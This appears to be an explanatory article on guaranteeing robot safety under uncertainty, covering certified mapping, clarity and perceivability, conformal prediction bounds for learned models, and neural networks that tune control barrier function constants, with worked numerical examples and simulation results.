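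The two-second rule did surprisingly well, keeping errors below 1% in every room and retaining somewhat more free space than the certified version. But two seconds is a guess that isn't based on the actual drift, and the 3 m rule for the distance grid was a much worse guess.

The same contrast showed up on a real rover. An operator drove it through a narrow tunnel, explored the area beyond, and then tried to reverse through the tunnel so that the camera could not see the walls again. With the standard map, the rover hit an obstacle while the screen showed it in the middle of the tunnel. With the certified map, the safety filter stopped it 15 cm short, which kept it safe but left it stuck outside the tunnel it was supposed to drive through. Agrawal and colleagues report the same behaviour in several trials but don't say how many.

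To limit this drawback, they suggest keeping both maps. The planner can use the large standard map to choose a route, while a filter such as gatekeeper checks safety against the certified map.

The weakest part of the argument is the error bound for each step. As far as Agrawal and colleagues know, no leading odometry software reports the uncertainty of the movement between consecutive images. The rover's software reported only the uncertainty accumulated since the start, so the team derived the uncertainty for each step by assuming a correlation of 0.99 between successive position errors. The proof is sound if the bound is right, but the rover's bound depended on that assumed correlation.

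### Can the robot learn enough in time?

Even a correct map covers only the area the sensors have reached. Suppose the car brakes at 5 m/s² and its sensor detects obstacles up to 12 m ahead. To guarantee that it can stop within that range, the car must keep its stopping distance, v²/10, to at most 12 m, which means driving below about 11 m/s. If the software takes half a second to process an image, the limit drops to about 8.7 m/s. A cleverer safety filter can't raise either limit, but doubling the sensing range to 24 m raises the no-delay limit to about 15.5 m/s.

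At the thesis defence in March 2025, Agrawal asked how to keep a robot within its safety constraints, and then what limits its ability to gather information. The second question goes back to Panagou's CAREER grant, a US National Science Foundation (NSF) award for early-career faculty. The grant, number 1942907, supported the observer and mapping papers. It ran from March 2020 to February 2025 and was worth $583,953.

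In the abstract, reproduced on the grants database Grantome, Panagou asks whether a machine can safely learn a given environment within a given time. The answer depends on how the machine moves, what it can sense and communicate, and which learning algorithm it uses. She calls an environment perceivable within that time if some safe control input lets the machine collect the data needed to learn the environment. If no such input exists, she asks what to change about the machine.

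Panagou describes perceivability as "a merging of reachability and observability". Reachability concerns which states a machine can get to in a given time with the inputs it has. Observability concerns whether its measurements are enough to work out a quantity it doesn't measure directly. A Mars rover that has to tell sand from rock needs both, because it must get close enough in time and its camera must be able to distinguish them. Reachability and observability also interact, as Agrawal notes in the thesis, because a rover that slips on sand explores more slowly.

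### Clarity

Agrawal and Panagou (2023), in *Sensor-based Planning and Control for Robotic Systems*, turned part of this idea into something a computer can calculate. They defined clarity, a number from 0 to 1 for how well a robot's data pin down a quantity. The general definition uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a single quantity whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with variance P, it reduces to

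q = 1/(1 + P)

A distance with a standard deviation of 2 m has a clarity of 0.2, and one with a standard deviation of 0.5 m has a clarity of 0.8. Clarity depends on the units. In centimetres, the second distance would have a clarity of about 0.0004, so a target such as 0.7 is meaningful only if the units are specified.

They proved that no estimator can have an expected squared error below 1/q − 1, which is 0.25 m² at a clarity q of 0.8. High clarity is therefore necessary for a good estimate, but it doesn't limit how large the error can be, so it doesn't supply the worst-case bound M that the controller needs for its safety margin.

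Clarity changes over time in a way that a planner can predict. While the sensor covers the quantity of interest,

dq/dt = (1 − q)²/R − Qq²

where R is the measurement noise and Q is how quickly the quantity itself wanders. Out of sensor range, the first term disappears and clarity decays. With a noisy sensor and a changing world, clarity levels off below 1 however long the robot keeps measuring. In one of their examples, a drone hovers over the sea to measure its temperature. Clarity rises by 49.7% between 10 and 20 seconds, but by only 2.6% between 160 and 320 seconds.

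Perceivability then becomes a reachability problem, with clarity added to the state. Agrawal and Panagou simulated two boats with identical sensors that could measure a quantity only inside a small patch of water. The current was too strong for either boat to stay there, so both had to keep looping back. One could move in any direction, while the other had a fixed speed through the water and a limited turning rate. Only the boat that could move in any direction reached a clarity of 0.7 within 10 seconds, so the quantity was perceivable for that boat alone.

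The general calculation took 450 seconds for the 10-second boat problem. For a drone with more state variables, a slightly finer grid needed over 60 GB of memory and crashed the program. If a CBF can be found, it can avoid this calculation. In a simulated drone landing, the CBF required the altitude to be at least twice the standard deviation of the estimated landing site, so a drone with a standard deviation of 0.5 m had to stay at least 1 m up. The filter slowed the descent until the estimate was good enough. Without the filter, the drone came down fast and missed the landing site. Each filtered command took under a millisecond to compute.

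I find the landing example the most convincing use of clarity, because what the robot knows becomes part of the safe set. The paper is still narrower in scope than the grant. Its formal definition of perceivability contains no safety requirement, and the theory assumes the robot's own state is known exactly. It also doesn't deal with faulty or malicious data, which the grant abstract includes.

Agrawal later used clarity to direct ten simulated robots that measured wind speeds taken from real weather data. Average clarity levelled off after about an hour, when information was going out of date as fast as the robots could replace it. Three robots did worse than ten. Agrawal again left it to future research to add safety constraints that depend on the information collected.

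### When nobody can supply the bound

A neural network that reads camera images rarely has a known maximum error. Agrawal acknowledges that the thesis deals almost exclusively with bounded errors, mainly because the mathematics is simpler, and that the maximum is often unavailable in practice. Agrawal also describes the methods as robust but not resilient, meaning that they tolerate errors up to a stated size but not outliers, misinformation or timing faults.

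An object that the network misses altogether is a different problem. In the car example, the 8 m margin applies to a wall that the software has detected. If the software misses a cyclist 9 m ahead, it has no estimated distance to subtract an error from, and increasing the margin for the wall doesn't help.

Treating everything unseen as an obstacle, as the gatekeeper quadrotor did, solves only part of this, because a sensor can wrongly report a region as free. Depth cameras often fail to detect glass, and mapping software usually marks the space between the camera and the surface it detects as free. If the camera detects a wall through a glass door, the software can therefore mark the space the door occupies as free. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the camera detects every obstacle in its field of view and that the obstacles don't move. They exclude glass and featureless surfaces from the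 scope of their paper.

For a conventional camera system, geometry can show which regions an object hides from view. But at the end of the thesis, Agrawal still does not know how to design a neural network that predicts obstacles directly from images and is guaranteed to identify hidden regions and moving obstacles correctly.

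## Learned models and guarantees that hold with a stated probability

A safety filter relies on a model of how the machine responds to commands. For instance, to check whether a car can still stop in time, the filter needs a figure for how hard the car can brake. Engineers can measure this on a test track and use a fixed number, or train a neural network to predict it from the speed, load and road surface. The network may well be more accurate on average, but nobody knows how wrong it could be on a new road.

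The proof that the car stays in its safe set depends on that prediction. Suppose the network predicts braking of 5 m/s², so the filter lets a car moving at 10 m/s get as close as 10 m to a wall before braking fully. If the car really brakes at 4 m/s², it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

More training doesn't provide the missing worst-case error bound. In theory, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as you like, but training may not find that network. *Neural Barriers* (2026), a paper on controllers that keep learning while they run, lists the obstacles as too little data, too little training time, and conditions that differ from those in the training data.

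Conformal prediction, the method Panagou names in her 2026 abstract, replaces the unknown worst case with a bound that holds with a chosen probability.

### A bound from past errors

Suppose engineers want a bound on a model's prediction error and accept a 10% chance that it will be too small next time. They run 99 braking tests that weren't used in training, record each prediction error, and take the 90th smallest as the bound.

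This works because the next error, if it comes from the same source as the other 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so no larger than the bound. With K errors and a miss rate δ, the rank to pick is (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

In their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) stress that conformal prediction needs no assumptions about how the network works or the shape of the error distribution. But it needs at least 9 recorded errors for a 10% miss rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% miss rate.

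If the bound is 1 m/s² and the network predicts braking of 5 m/s², the filter uses 4 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 12.5 m instead of 10 m, so a car 20 m from the wall has a margin of 7.5 m. The calculation is the same as for a bounded sensor error, except that the bound comes from data and will sometimes be wrong.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, including the collection of the 99 errors. For any one set of 99 errors, the true success rate will usually lie between about 83% and 95%, according to a formula that Lindemann and colleagues give. A team that wants to be 95% sure of getting at least 90% can choose a larger bound. With 999 errors, the simplest correction in the survey sets the bound at the 939th smallest error instead of the 900th. With 99 errors, that correction gives no finite bound.

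The 90% figure is also an average over situations. If nine stops in ten are on dry roads, a bound that holds for 95% of dry stops and only 45% of wet ones still holds for 90% of all stops. Lindemann and colleagues describe ways to make the bound larger where errors tend to be larger, but a separate guarantee for every situation is impossible without further assumptions. The bound also doesn't limit how bad the other 10% of errors can be.

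A bigger problem for a controller is that the probability of every bound holding can shrink with each step. Suppose the filter uses a new prediction at each of 50 steps, and each bound holds with 90% probability. If the steps are independent, all 50 bounds hold only about 0.5% of the time, since 0.9^50 is about 0.005.

One solution is to divide the allowed 10% among the steps, which leaves 0.2% for each. This works even if the steps are not independent, but it needs at least 499 recorded errors per step and tends to give large bounds. A less wasteful method treats a whole run as one data point. The engineers record the largest error in each of 99 test runs and take the 90th smallest of these 99 values. That bound covers every step of a new run with 90% probability.

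Either way, the run must have a fixed length. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out forward invariance, which is central to Panagou's definition of safety, because invariance covers all later times. The risk also adds up over repeated runs, so a car with a 0.1% chance of exceeding its error bound on each trip has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent trips. Exceeding the bound doesn't necessarily cause a crash, but the proof then no longer applies.

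### When the controller changes the data

The ranking argument assumes that the old errors and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Data from a moving machine usually violate this assumption, because errors a tenth of a second apart tend to be similar and the weather can change between calibration and use.

The controller can also cause the change. Suppose engineers calibrate a predictor of other drivers' movements while their car follows closely behind the vehicle in front. The resulting error bound makes the car leave a larger gap. Other drivers start cutting into the gap, which they rarely did during calibration, so the errors measured then no longer show how accurate the predictor is.

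If engineers can limit how much the data will change, they can choose a larger bound that allows for it. Lindemann and colleagues describe such a method, called robust conformal prediction, and warn that a large change can make the bound infinite. This suggests updating the controller in small steps. The engineers would change it slightly, use a bound that allows for the expected reaction from other drivers, collect new data and repeat. But someone still has to specify how strongly those drivers will react to each change.

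Another approach reweights the old errors so that those from conditions like the present count for more. *Neural Barriers* applies this reweighting to a queue of recent data while the network is still learning. In the standard version, the engineers have to know how much more or less likely each condition has become, which is rarely easy when a robot is in a new place.

Adaptive conformal prediction asks for less. It adjusts the miss rate while the machine runs:

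new rate = old rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the rate adjusts. With a target of 10% and γ at 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 10% to 5.5%. If there are 99 recent errors, the bound then moves from the 90th smallest error to the 95th. Each success raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine successes cancel one miss.

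### Predicting other robots

*Safety-Critical Control with Offline-Online Neural Network Inference* (Zhang, Yong and Panagou, 2024), which appeared at the American Control Conference in 2025, applies this rule to a robot moving among others. A small neural network models the other robots' motion rather than the robot's own. It learns from recorded data and keeps adjusting to new observations. At each step, adaptive conformal prediction bounds the network's error, and the robot's CBF condition has to hold for every motion within that bound.

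The guarantee comes from an earlier proof that such bounds hold on average over time, with a shortfall that shrinks as the run gets longer. With the settings above and a starting rate of 10%, the guaranteed average is 87% after 100 steps and 89.7% after 1,000. The proof doesn't require exchangeable data and holds for any choice of past errors.

That generality makes the guarantee weaker. A useless rule could achieve the same average by giving an enormous bound nine times in ten and a bound of zero the tenth time. Ten misses in 100 steps also meet a 90% target even if they are consecutive, and at 20 steps per second, consecutive misses would leave the robot with wrong bounds for half a second, perhaps just as another robot swerves.

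The method also requires someone to know a worst-case value. After three misses in a row, the adjusted rate in the example would fall below zero, and no recorded error would be large enough to serve as the bound. Zhang and colleagues then sensibly use the largest physically possible value, such as the other robot's top speed.

The safety result also assumes that the robot observes everyone's state exactly and that the others' motion changes no faster than a known limit. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the method in simulation. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply similar online adjustment to a learned filter, which also inevitably makes errors.

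### A drone that learns the wind

Cherenson and Panagou (2026) return to modeling the machine's own motion in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*. Their simulated drone uses a neural network to predict the forces from wind and drag, and it updates all the network's weights in flight.

The network's error is harder to measure here because the network predicts acceleration, while the drone measures only quantities like position, speed and tilt. Cherenson and Panagou therefore compare predicted and measured changes in speed over a time window. If the model predicts that the drone will gain 1 m/s in half a second and the drone gains 1.2 m/s, the 0.2 m/s difference is the combined effect of everything the model missed. They take the largest such difference over any part of the window.

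To convert this into a limit on the error at each instant, they assume that the unexplained force changes no faster than a known rate. If the unexplained acceleration changes by at most 2 m/s³, and the remainder is 0.2 m/s over half a second, then that acceleration never exceeded about 0.9 m/s² during the half second.

The controller plans half a second ahead, so it needs an error bound that covers all ten steps. But it can measure the true error only after those steps have passed. Cherenson and Panagou keep ten separate thresholds and update one at each step, when the data for its last prediction become available. A threshold rises if the error exceeded it and falls slightly otherwise.

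In the simulation, the drone had 5 s to fly 9 m in gusty wind, passing three spheres and going through a narrow gap between two of them. The target was for the bound to be large enough 90% of the time.

| Method | Bound large enough | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal bound, network adapts | 98.77% | Passed through the gap |
| Conformal bound, network frozen | 94.0% | Could not enter the gap |
| Bound from a disturbance observer | 50% | Hit an obstacle |

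The method's value is clearest with the frozen network. That network's predictions were poor, so the bound grew and the drone stayed out of a gap it could not safely enter. With a better network, the drone was also safe and performed better.

These results seem to come from one 5 s flight each, and the theorem guarantees little about a flight this short. It guarantees that the drone will be safe in at least 90% of half-second windows in the long run, but in 5 s each of the ten thresholds receives only about nine updates. The theorem also assumes that the controller can always find a safe command for the current bound. The simulated force includes random noise, which is hard to reconcile with a known limit on how fast the force changes.

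### Letting a network tune the filter

In the work above, a network predicts motion and the filter allows for errors in the prediction. Panagou's group has also used a network to choose the filter's parameters, such as α, which determines how early the filter intervenes. A low α makes the machine slow, and a high one can make the filter react too late.

In the example of the car and the wall, the network only has to judge whether the filter's constants work from the car's present state. With the plain distance as h, the filter has two such constants. Setting both to 1 per second isn't safe everywhere, because at 10 m from the wall and 10 m/s the filter requires twice the braking the car has. But a car that starts 20 m away at 10 m/s never gets into that state, because the filter slows it earlier and never requires more than 3.7 m/s². With both constants at 2 per second, the same car would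 coast to 10 m before the filter acted, and the required braking would rise to 7.4 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The controller can choose new constants as the car moves.

Kim, Kee and Panagou (2024) introduced this idea for a wheeled robot in *Learning to Refine Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions*. Kim, Beard and Panagou (2025), in *How to Adapt Control Barrier Functions?*, then proved that a machine stays safe if it always switches to suitable new constants before the guarantee for the old ones runs out. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, a longer paper revised in 2026, adds conformal prediction and more machines.

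Checking every candidate by simulation would take too long in flight. The group instead runs simulations beforehand and trains three neural networks on the results. For each candidate pair of constants, the networks predict how risky the next few seconds will be and how much time the machine will lose. The controller then applies two checks:

1. If the three networks disagree too much, the situation is probably unlike the training data, and the controller rejects the candidate.
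2. Each network also predicts a spread of possible risks. The average of the worst 5% must stay below a limit, even for the most pessimistic network.

From the candidates that pass, the controller picks the one with the best predicted progress.

In the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues set the limit on disagreement by hand. The longer paper sets it using conformal prediction, with 200,000 simulated trajectories for each machine. This guarantees that disagreement will stay below the limit throughout at least 95% of new trajectories like those in the calibration data, so the filter rarely rejects a familiar situation by mistake. The guarantee does not limit how often the filter accepts an unfamiliar situation or how often the machine crashes. The second check depends on the networks' own estimates of risk, and no theorem shows that those estimates are right.

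The simulations are still encouraging. The table gives the failure rate over 100 trials and the average time of the successful ones. A failure is a collision or a state where the filter cannot find an acceptable command.

| Constants | Wheeled robot | Drone in 2D | Drone in 3D | Car, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, low | 0%, 31.1 s | 1%, 29.2 s | 0%, 24.6 s | 0%, 19.9 s |
| Fixed, high | 39%, 10.3 s | 4%, 11.6 s | 21%, 12.5 s | 84%, 4.2 s |
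| Chosen by the networks | 0%, 10.8 s | 0%, 16.8 s | 0%, 15.1 s | 1%, 9.8 s |

With adapted constants, the wheeled robot had no failures in 100 trials and was almost as fast as with the reckless setting. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

Another comparison in the longer paper shows that the checks guarantee little on their own. A version whose networks received information about only the nearest obstacle failed in 11% of trials with the wheeled robot and the 2D drone, and in 2% with the 3D drone. It used the same kind of checks, so bad choices of constants could pass them. Giving the networks information about all nearby obstacles removed the failures.

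Kim and colleagues also simulated an aircraft with rotors for vertical take-off and landing and wings for cruising. It had to slow from 20 m/s, pass an obstacle, hover and land. With low constants, it made a large detour upwards and took about 13.5 s. With high constants, it crashed. With adapted constants, it flew under the obstacle and landed in about 10 s.

This is probably the VTOL work mentioned in Panagou's 2026 abstract, since the longer paper combines it with conformal prediction. But the abstract doesn't name a paper, and its description of uncertainty quantification would also fit the drone study. None of the adaptive-constant results involve a real aircraft. Kim and colleagues say real flights would also have to deal with sensor errors, unmodelled forces and computing delays.

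### Is a probability enough?

Some researchers prefer to prove what a network can do for every input in a given range. Lindemann and colleagues don't use this approach because the problem is NP-hard and exact methods can become impractically slow as networks grow. Faster methods overestimate the range of possible outputs and may fail to confirm that a safe network is safe. Conformal prediction works with any network and takes little computing, but its guarantee will sometimes fail.

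Whether that is a good exchange depends on the consequences of a failure. A long-run average makes sense when a drone drifts slightly off course and recovers, but much less sense when it crashes, because there are no later flights to average over.

Engineers can choose a miss rate much lower than 10%, but a lower rate requires more data. If a car may exceed its error bound on only one trip in a million, the basic method needs 999,999 recorded trips, all representative of the trips to come. Conformal prediction is therefore much better suited to frequent errors that a machine can record while operating, such as errors in predicting wind force, than to rare events such as a camera failing to detect a cyclist.
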